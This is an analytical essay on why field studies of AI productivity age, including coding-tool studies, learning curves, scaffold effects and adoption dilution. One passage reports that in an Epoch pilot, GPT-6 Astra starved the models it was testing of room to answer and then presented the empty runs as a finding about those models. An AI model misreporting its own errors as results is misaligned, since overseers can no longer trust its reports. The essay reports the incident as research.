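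Even a large gain on one part of a job may do little for the whole. Imas points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for reviews. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of the week. A tool that doubles coding speed lets the developer get 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25 times as much done in a week. A later tool that makes coding ten times as fast raises that to 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56. Compared with the first tool, the later one makes coding five times as fast but increases the developer's total output by only 25%.

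Productivity can also jump after a modest improvement if a model becomes just reliable enough that people stop redoing its work. A forecaster can use the growth factor to estimate how much the tools have changed since a trial, but not to scale up the trial's result.

### Which conclusions age fastest

Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how far a conclusion is still supported after the models and tools have changed. One study can contain several claims that become outdated at different rates, so Iacono suggests judging each claim separately.

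Claims about what AI can or cannot do, and about which model is best, tend to age fastest. Iacono gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, although not under identical conditions. A paper could correctly report that GPT-4o failed on most of the problems, but the claim that AI cannot solve most of them was false once GPT-5 came out. Claims about a product's speed, price and refusals can go out of date just as quickly, sometimes without a new model.

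Typical errors may persist even as scores improve, so Iacono recommends retesting a few representative failures. Findings about trust, learning, workflow and institutions often last longer, since people and organisations change more slowly than models. This ranking of claims is a proposal that nobody has yet tested as a guide to when results go out of date.

Some findings from the consultants' trial go out of date faster than others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose one task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, and consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse on it than those without. The finding that AI gets this task wrong depends on GPT-4 and may have stopped being true within one or two model releases. Professionals also followed a confident but mistaken answer, and because that finding is about people, it could hold for any model that still makes convincing mistakes.

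A measured uplift, such as METR's 19% increase in task completion time, falls between these categories because it depends on both the model and how people work with it. The finding that developers didn't notice the slowdown may hold for longer, because it concerns how people judge their own speed.

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that using an old model does not make a result wrong, and that only a rerun can show whether a newer model would change it. Findings about people can also become outdated when models change. In the customer-support study, less experienced agents gained 30–35% while the most skilled gained very little, and Imas notes that the assistant was well suited to retrieving unwritten know-how from past conversations. That pattern depends on a person handling the conversation with the assistant's advice, so it no longer applies if a newer model deals with the customer alone.

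## Which field results have changed with newer models

People who dismiss an old trial because its models are out of date assume that a better model would have changed the result. How fast a result goes out of date depends on both the models and the outcome:

rate of ageing = rate of model change × sensitivity of the outcome to the model

Suppose the length of tasks that models can handle doubles three times a year. If each doubling cuts completion time by 5 percentage points, a year-old trial is off by 15 points. If each doubling cuts it by 1 point, the trial is off by 3 points, less than the sampling error of most trials.

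To estimate how much a result depends on the AI tool, researchers have to measure the same outcome with successive tools. Three large studies of software development come close to this. None randomised access to AI, so their estimates are less reliable than a trial's, but the studies cover years instead of weeks.

### Three generations of coding tools

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. By 2026 many apparent non-users were using AI privately, so they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

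Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the total gain to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions that users can install, rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 30% with all three tools.

How much a result changes with newer tools depends heavily on what the study counts. A developer with all three tools makes 2 times as many commits as one with autocomplete alone (2.8 ÷ 1.4), but only 1.18 times as many releases (1.3 ÷ 1.1). A 2022 estimate of the effect on commits is therefore badly out of date, while an estimate for releases from the same year is still roughly right.

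Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. If code and human effort have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), the output of a stage is:

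output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code, effort and output all start at 1, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and ten times the code raises it to 1.26. Adding more code cannot raise output further unless human effort increases or AI takes over some of the human work.

The comparison with the previous year overstates the effect of AI if anything else made developers more active in the later year. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, so the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Their data on releases miss most software that companies build for their own use.

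Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four app marketplaces from mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The new apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them.

### Assistants and agents in 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied companies instead of individuals. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, and cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and updates to Jira, a system for listing and assigning work.

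The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compared the change in each firm's output after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted AI or never did. This staggered difference-in-differences design measures the effect of AI only if output would have changed similarly in both groups without it.

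The researchers estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision:

| Outcome | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Jira issues and larger projects completed | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

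Agents affected coding two to five times as much as assistants did, but the estimates for agents rule out a gain of more than 12% in finished work. Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become bigger, which would hide a gain, and found no change in the time they would expect an engineer to need per issue.

The researchers attribute the loss of gains from agents to code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it joins the main code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

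These effects on coding are far smaller than those on GitHub. One likely reason is that Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as treated once it adopts a tool, including engineers who rarely use it. Across the studies, though, newer tools greatly increased the amount of code, while the amount of finished software rose much less.

### A company that told its staff to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

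The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, with most of the gain coming as developers' use accumulated.

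That estimate depends on the method. The researchers' preferred model gives an average gain of 22% over all the months in which developers used AI. Two methods that never use existing adopters as the comparison group give gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The rest of the increase to 2.09 reached everyone at about the same time in early 2026. Better models may have caused some of it, for instance through AI tools outside the usage logs, but other company-wide changes may have too. He and colleagues conclude that AI's total effect is between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, and that they cannot narrow this range with their data.

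Anthropic released three major models during the study, and the researchers tested whether AI users' lead over non-users grew after each release. The extra gain was 17% after Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about zero after Opus 4.5. After Opus 4.6, the estimate was a loss of 22%. None of these estimates was statistically significant, and the same test with a made-up release date in August 2025 showed a gain of 9%.

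The test was too weak to show that better models make no difference. Only 36 developers still worked without AI after the release of Opus 4.6. The logs did not record which model anyone used, and developers took months to switch. The p-value for Sonnet 4.5 implies an interval of roughly −1% to +39%, so the data are compatible with a large benefit. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also rose from near zero to about 90%, and it rose fastest after Opus 4.5 came out, which hints that models mattered.

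Demirer and colleagues report that the effects in their data follow the timing of major model launches. Their comparison group comes from a year earlier, so they can detect an improvement that reaches almost every developer at once. But this also makes it easier to mistake some other change for the effect of a model.

He and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. The company they studied was keen on AI, set no limit on spending and pressed its staff to use the tools. It also had many new repositories, where the gain was 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in repositories from before 2022. The count of pull requests also leaves out problems that arise later, such as extra work for reviewers.

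Developers are unlikely to have gamed the target by splitting their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and working on more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured the value of the extra code.

The upper bound applies to other companies using the same tools. Later models could exceed it, and there have been several releases since the data ended in April 2026.

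### What the newest models do without a person

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job*, an early description of the idea from Epoch, proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

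Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

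A trial with human users measures something different, because users can correct or discard bad output. Suppose an employee takes ten hours to write a report alone, but only four and a half hours to request, check and repair an AI draft that fails Epoch's standard. The uplift is still 10 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 2.2. Epoch's result therefore shows that someone still has to check and repair the work, but not that the newest models give people little help.

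Pass/fail scoring also doesn't show a model's progress until the model reaches the pass mark. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, so the average understates how much the models have improved.

### Causes that better models remove and causes that remain

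The causes of a small measured gain differ in how much they depend on the model.

| Cause of a small gain | Likely effect of a better model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Removes much of it | More capable tools had larger effects on coding in both multi-tool studies |
| Missing context about a project | Removes part of it, if the tools can find what they need | Little gain in the company's older repositories, even by 2026 |
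| Human review | Little, unless the code needs less checking or AI does the checking | Longer reviews at the 718 firms and at the company with the target |
| Coordination and meetings | Little | No separate estimate; part of the gap between code and finished work |
| Approval, release and finding users | Little | Smaller gains in releases than in commits, and no rise in app use |

The causes in the first two rows probably contributed a lot to the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial. METR's later estimate of −18% for ten of the same developers fits that explanation, though its interval is wide. The causes in the other three rows matter more when a large firm sees only a small gain in finished output, and that gain will probably change more slowly.

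A better model will shorten human reviews if they take longer because the code is poor, but it may lengthen the queue by producing even more changes if reviewers already have too many to read. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which points partly to quality. He et al. found no more rounds of revision for AI-authored pull requests than for others, even though the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion. Reviewers' time seems to have been the shortage at that company, where the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

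### Whether agents can take over review

Human review limits output, but an agent that could check code as well as a colleague would remove much of the delay. Gains in finished software could then quickly catch up with gains in coding.

The company with the target has already made some progress towards this. The share of its pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with written comments from people fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI approve some changes.

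Two measures showed no large drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these crude measures miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and some of the damage from weak review could take more than a few months to appear.

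There is also direct evidence that AI makes a worse judge than an expert. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. In one example, a judge could discover that an image from GPT-5.5 was fake only by opening the 3D project and inspecting its geometry, which a judge that cannot reliably operate the software will not do. The paper also cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test on professional tasks, in which an automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

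That gap is small and concerns grading finished work, not reviewing code. Code is also easier to check automatically than most work. The evidence so far is that one company could replace much of its human review without an obvious rise in faults, and that AI judges still miss things experts catch.

If more firms follow, results about finished output could suddenly go out of date. A trial in which a person must approve every change measures the firm's rules as well as its tools, and the firm can change those rules without waiting for a new model.

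## Users new to the tools and studies too short to show learning

A trial result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because people get better at using it. New users give the AI tasks it can't do and leave out information it needs. They also check its output slowly, since they don't yet know where it tends to go wrong. These problems lessen with practice, so a short trial can measure a slowdown from a tool that later saves time.

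### How a learning curve lowers the average

Suppose a developer has work each week that takes ten hours by hand. With a new AI tool it takes 13 hours in the first week and an hour less each week after that, until it levels off at eight hours in the sixth week. The measured effect then depends on when the study ends:

| Study length | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
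| 4 weeks | 40 | 46 | +15% |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 79 | −1% |
| 26 weeks | 260 | 223 | −14% |
| Sixth week onwards only | 10 a week | 8 a week | −20% |

Even the six-month average understates what a practised user gains. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting results week by week. But if a better model comes out during the study, the later results reflect both practice and the new model.

### What METR's trial found about practice

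Becker and colleagues looked for signs that inexperience had caused the 19% slowdown. Of the developers in the trial, 93% had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours. Only 44% had used Cursor, the editor most developers used when working with AI in the trial. During training, METR checked that each developer could get Cursor to edit their own code, accept its changes and return to an earlier version.

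AI slowed developers by similar amounts whether or not they had used Cursor before. The slowdown also stayed about the same when the researchers left out each developer's first AI-allowed tasks, up to eight of them. A lack of basic skills is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown.

These checks cover very little practice, though. Judging by the hours in the paper, each developer spent only about 20 hours on tasks that allowed AI, which is half a week's work for someone who uses the tool all day. Since developers did 8.5 such tasks on average, leaving out the first eight discards most of the data.

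The researchers also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had already used Cursor, including use before the trial. Developers showed no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Only one developer seemed to have passed 50 hours, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* put the gain at 38% but warned that one person is not very representative.

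After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience with Cursor and had used it for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Adding their tasks to the group with more than 50 hours of experience moved that group's estimated speedup from 25% to roughly zero.

Data from one or two people cannot show whether practice with a tool caused a gain. The trial's standard error on the log scale was about 0.08 for 246 tasks. A single developer did about 15 tasks, so if those varied as much as the rest, the standard error would be roughly 0.08 × √(246 ÷ 15), or about 0.32. The 95% interval around a 25% saving would then run from a 60% saving to a 41% slowdown. More tasks would narrow the interval but not prove that practice caused the gain, because people whom a tool helps are likely to use it more.

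### Whether the trial tested beginners

Willison initially thought the result mainly reflected how learning AI tools slows developers down, because the tools take much longer to master than most people expect. He pointed out that 56% of participants had never used Cursor and that one of those who gained most was among the most experienced. He wrote this before METR corrected a second developer's hours.

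Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with similar or less experience of their tools. He added that before the result was known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked only about experience with prompting, which over 90% of participants had. Cursor is a modified version of VS Code, which most participants knew, and people generally thought VS Code users could pick it up easily. The experts who forecast the result knew about the participants' experience and still expected a large speedup.

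Rush's first argument is a good reason to doubt that inexperience explains why this trial differed from earlier ones, but it provides little evidence on whether experienced users would also have been slower. The forecasts are weaker evidence, since the experts could have underestimated the learning curve too. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial could not test this.

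A participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, describes a skill that basic training can miss. The developer often looked at social media while a prompt ran and stayed there long after it had finished. They discovered only after the trial that Cursor could ring a bell when a prompt finished. Someone can work for months without finding such a feature, even though it takes a minute to learn.

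METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. By then the developers had better tools and another year of practice, and METR's second trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Output over months of use

At the company that told its staff to double output, pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI. He et al. found that output then kept rising with accumulated use, measured as the total number of AI-written lines up to the previous month. In their preferred model, a tenfold increase in that total is associated with about 6% more pull requests. They warn that a short study would capture only the initial 12%.

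This apparent learning curve could arise without any learning. Productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster, and a busy project can raise both use and output. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier months, which removes stable differences between people but not changes in workload. Average monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so some of the gain may come from buying more AI work.

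The timing of the output gains fits gradual learning poorly. Average output was 1.32 times the expected level three months after adoption, 1.27 times after six months and 1.41 times after nine. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much from the first month, while light users gained nothing. Accumulated use also predicted output better than months since adoption did. However, the data are monthly, so a learning curve lasting only a few weeks might not show up.

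Output can also rise with use over periods too short for much learning. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared different weeks for the same 16,223 Microsoft engineers. The engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most than in weeks they didn't use it. Their use both rose and fell over time, so most of the difference probably reflects what they were doing that week.

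*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a later study at Microsoft, followed engineers who were using Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. Over almost four months, they merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without these agents. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, with widely overlapping intervals, so it did not visibly grow with practice after the first weeks. But the engineers were early adopters at a company that had offered other forms of Copilot for years, so they may have had less to learn than most.

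In an older study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), security teams that adopted a Copilot assistant showed no significant improvement for two months, then resolved incidents 30% faster in the third. The third month's result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it differed from the second month's. The researchers suggest that organisations needed time to learn, but also that analysts may have started using the tool at different times.

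Randomised trials lasting months are better evidence, but a long trial does not guarantee that workers get much practice. Microsoft ran a six-month trial of an assistant for emails, documents and meetings at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. According to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), the trial was that long to give the 7,137 workers time to fit the tool into their work. Half of them received access, and the median worker had only one close colleague who also had it, so there were few people to learn from.

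*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) analyzed over 6,000 workers in the experiment and found that nearly 40% of those with access used the assistant regularly. If regular users saved 10% of their time on a task and the others saved nothing, the average saving among workers with access would be about 4%. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on regular users separately.

A longer trial also makes the tested tool older. These two papers appeared about 19 months after the experiment began.

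If practice mattered a lot, measured gains should have grown as programmers became used to AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no such growth in studies of programming. The pooled gain settled at about a third of a standard deviation as the researchers added studies published from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that neither model capability nor users' skill with AI may be the main cause of the gains.

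A cumulative average changes slowly because it includes every earlier study. If ten early studies average 0.3 and the next five average 0.6, the cumulative average rises only to 0.4. The participants also differ from study to study, so one cannot tell from the trend whether individuals improved.

### Gains that fade and costs that come late

A short study can also make AI look too good. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that adopted it later or never did. Cursor raised the number of commits and lines of code at first. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues' summary, the gain faded in the second month and was gone by the third, so a one-month study would have missed the decline.

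Murphy-Hill and colleagues give two possible reasons why the gain at Microsoft lasted longer. The engineers there used newer tools, and the researchers followed the same people over time. The second reason could matter because a project's average can fall when less enthusiastic contributors start using the tool, even if nobody's own gain fades.

People may also use AI more carefully when researchers are watching. The participant who drifted to social media said they did so much less during METR's trial because they were being more conscientious. If others behaved the same way, AI would slow them down more in ordinary work than it did in the trial.

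Repairing poor code written by AI can take more time than the AI first saved. Suppose AI saves a team 20 hours this month, but its code needs an extra five hours of repairs in each of the next six months. A one-month study would count the 20 hours saved but not the 30 hours of later repairs.

The evidence on maintenance is mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* found that code became more complex over the longer term in projects that adopted Cursor. A study of the company by He and colleagues cites a controlled experiment that found no maintenance penalty when developers later extended code that others had written with AI.

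Experts may also get worse because they stop practising, and novices may never become good. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls these effects "deskilling" and "never-skilling". A productivity trial would usually end before either had much effect on output.

In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Anthropic tested how AI affects learning a new skill. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had to write two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

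The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several spent up to 11 minutes writing queries, nearly a third of the time allowed, which is the kind of delay new users face.

Participants' speed and quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Four who handed it all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Participants chose these approaches themselves and the groups are tiny, so the differences may reflect who was in each group. They also took the quiz minutes after the task, so the results don't show whether the gap would last.

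Other studies suggest that the loss depends on how people use AI and who they are. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse once they could no longer get it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to teams at elite contests. Both results are associations, and may arise partly because people who struggle turn to AI more.

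Employers could miss such losses for a long time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on workplace AI use show how people apply their existing skills far more readily than they show whether people are gaining new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

A loss of skill can make AI look more useful, as Rush pointed out in his reply to Willison. Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, an uplift of 1.25. A year later the developer is out of practice and needs 120 minutes without AI, but still 80 with it. The uplift is now 1.5, which a forecaster could mistake for progress in AI, although the developer works no faster with AI than before.

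### Skills that go out of date

Practice with one kind of tool may not transfer to the next. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) treat assistants inside an editor and coding agents as distinct ways of working. With an early assistant, a developer accepts, changes or rejects suggestions while typing. With an agent, a developer has to describe a whole task, decide how much freedom to give the agent and check a large change at the end. A developer who is quick with an assistant can therefore have little practice in the skills an agent requires.

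Working with agents also involves preparation that helps with later work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom described directing agents as a new kind of work. Developers were also recording their unwritten knowledge as context and standards for the AI to follow. The models in METR's 2025 trial lacked this kind of knowledge, and participants had little time to write it down during a few weeks of short tasks.

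Experience with an older tool can make people more likely to try a new one without making them more likely to keep using it. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' data, engineers who had used Copilot in their editor had 49–83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who hadn't. But their odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks after trying it were 12–15% lower. The researchers suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to fall back on.

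Companies can also drop a tool before their employees have used it for long. The company that He and colleagues studied stopped using Cursor in February 2026, a year after its Cursor usage logs began, and by then most of its AI use had moved to Claude Code. So METR's comparison of developers with more and less than 50 hours of Cursor experience concerns a skill that some workplaces no longer need.

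Users have to do some of their learning again whenever the tools change. If a tool takes two months to master and is replaced after eight, and none of the skill carries over, users are still learning for a quarter of the time. A forecaster who adjusts an old trial's results to represent fully practised users would then overestimate the gain in an ordinary workplace. The adjustment makes more sense for researchers at AI companies if they get new tools early and use them all day.

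## How well a trial draws out what the model can do

Even an experienced user can get poor results from a strong model if the trial provides a weak set-up. Elicitation means getting a model to perform near its best through tools, prompts, settings and spending. Researchers put very different amounts of effort into elicitation, so two trials of the same model can reach different results even if both measure correctly.

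### What a set-up includes

Suppose two firms test the same model on fixing bugs. At one, developers paste code into a chat window and copy the answers back. At the other, the model runs in a scaffold that lets it read the whole project, run the tests and try again if they fail. The firms may also give the model different context, such as a guide to the project's conventions, and different permissions, such as whether it can install software without asking. A spending limit also determines how long the model can reason and how many attempts it gets.

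Minor settings can matter too. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a mid-sized Qwen model in three scaffolds, also called harnesses. The model solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the other two. The shortfall was associated with answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue.

Researchers don't always know what set-up they are testing. Many of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed could not be sure which version of a model their participants had, and companies often change safety filters or standing instructions without announcing it.

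### The same model in different scaffolds

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a large difference between scaffolds on a set of 39 tasks. In each task, an agent had to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a particular result. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, but only 20 in an open-source scaffold called CORE-Agent.

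| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The model developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so researchers can't pick a good scaffold without testing it with their model. Reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, but were the same for GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, and for Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent and OpenCode.

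GPT-5.4 seems to have done so badly because it often tried to read the answer off an image of a chart. In the logs, it did this in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. When agents did this because they had given up on the paper's code, they were right only about half the time.

A gap of this size would greatly change the result of a field trial. Suppose a researcher needs 100 minutes to reproduce a result by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and does the whole job by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the average is 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 25 minutes, an uplift of 4. If it succeeds 51% of the time, the average is 20 + 0.49 × 100 = 69 minutes, an uplift of about 1.45.

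Most comparisons find much smaller differences, though. Liu and Han tested seven models and repeated runs using the same scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed a median of 13%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences they measured were within 5 points.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant gain from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code or GPT-5 in Codex instead of in METR's own simpler or more general scaffolds. Giving Opus 4.5 four times the computing budget in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a coding benchmark, none of four models scored higher in any of three alternative scaffolds than in a minimal one, and one model scored 29 points lower in one of the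 alternatives.

A bad match between model and scaffold can therefore ruin a result, but switching between good scaffolds usually changes little. If participants in an old trial used a popular coding agent, a forecaster has little reason to raise the estimate much for better scaffolds alone. Liu and Han cite a study that ran the same model with 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold and found no significant gain, although the amount of text processed nearly doubled.

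*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that scaffolds running the same model differed by at most 8 points in tasks solved, but by up to 40 times in tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per solved task. Participants using a scaffold that needs more tokens could exhaust a fixed budget much sooner, and they may also wait longer for answers.

None of these tests includes a user. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in as the agent works, and METR saw GPT-5 in Codex end runs by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. A scaffold that doesn't raise benchmark scores could still save people time by making the agent's work easier to steer or check.

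The step from a coding assistant to an agent seems to matter more. In April and May 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students work on programming tasks with both GitHub Copilot and OpenHands, an agent (*Code with Me or for Me?*, 2025). With the agent, the students' work was correct about 35% more often and took about half as much of their own time. The students used Copilot every week and had never used an agent, so practice favoured Copilot.

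The agent always ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while participants could choose among several models in Copilot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Three of the four authors work for the company behind OpenHands. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the main model in METR's slowdown trial, and the comparison with Copilot suggests that developers could get more from it than a typical assistant provided.

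### Offering AI and using it

Statisticians call the average effect of offering people AI, whether or not they use it, the intention-to-treat effect. It is usually smaller than the effect of using the tool because, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts it, "non-adopters dilute the measured effect". If the offer changes nothing for people who don't use the tool, and nobody in the comparison group uses it, then:

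average effect of the offer = share who use it × average effect on users

If 60% of workers use the tool and it saves them 30% of their time, the trial measures an average saving of 0.6 × 30% = 18%. A forecaster who knows the share of workers using the tool can recover the 30% by dividing 18% by 0.6. The same formula does not work for uplift. A 30% time saving is a 43% uplift, and multiplying that by 0.6 gives 26%, but an 18% time saving is a 22% uplift.

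*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Alibaba ran in early 2024. The company gave a random half of 5,940 new customer service agents an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%. Agents used a suggestion in 28.7% of chats on an average day. Dividing 7.9% by 0.287 gives about 27.5%, close to the researchers' own estimate of 27.6% for the effect of use.

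The researchers also tested whether access alone changed anything. About 18% of the agents with access never used a suggestion, and the researchers found no significant effect on them. This supports the formula, but the study counted an agent as using the assistant only if they sent its text, with or without edits. An agent who read a suggestion and then typed their own version counted as a non-user in that chat. If reading suggestions without sending them helped, the 27.6% figure is too high.

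The effect on agents who used the assistant also differs from the effect the firm would get by making everyone use it. Agents with lower customer ratings used the assistant more, and their ratings improved most. Among the agents with the best ratings, the assistant lowered customer satisfaction and led more customers to come back with the same problem.

The estimated effect of using an AI system can depend heavily on who counts as a user. In Microsoft's six-month trial of an office assistant, access cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* puts the effect at 3.6 hours for workers who used the assistant in at least half the weeks. This estimate attributes the whole saving to these regular users, although over 90% of workers with access tried the assistant at least once. If occasional users saved time too, 3.6 hours is an overestimate.

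Use varied between the firms in that trial, from 6.3% of weeks at one to 75% at another. If a tool saved 30% in the weeks people used it and nothing in the others, the first firm would measure a saving of about 2% and the second 22.5%. The measured effect of offering a tool can therefore go out of date without any new model, just because more people start using it. Forecasters should look for the rate of use as well as the headline effect.

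### What METR's trial drew out of its models

Developers in METR's 2025 trial could choose their tools, and they prompted a model in about 84% of the recorded tasks that allowed AI and 6% of those that didn't. Dividing the trial's 19% slowdown by this 78-point difference gives a slowdown of about 24% on tasks where developers prompted a model only because AI was allowed. This estimate is rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks, and it ignores autocomplete, which developers used on most tasks that allowed AI.

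Becker and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out that the developers got too little out of the models. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of AI-allowed tasks and its chat on 48%, so they often had the editor's best scaffolding. But they used the "thinking" mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, on only 25% of tasks in the recordings. In normal use, Cursor also sampled no more than a few thousand tokens from a model.

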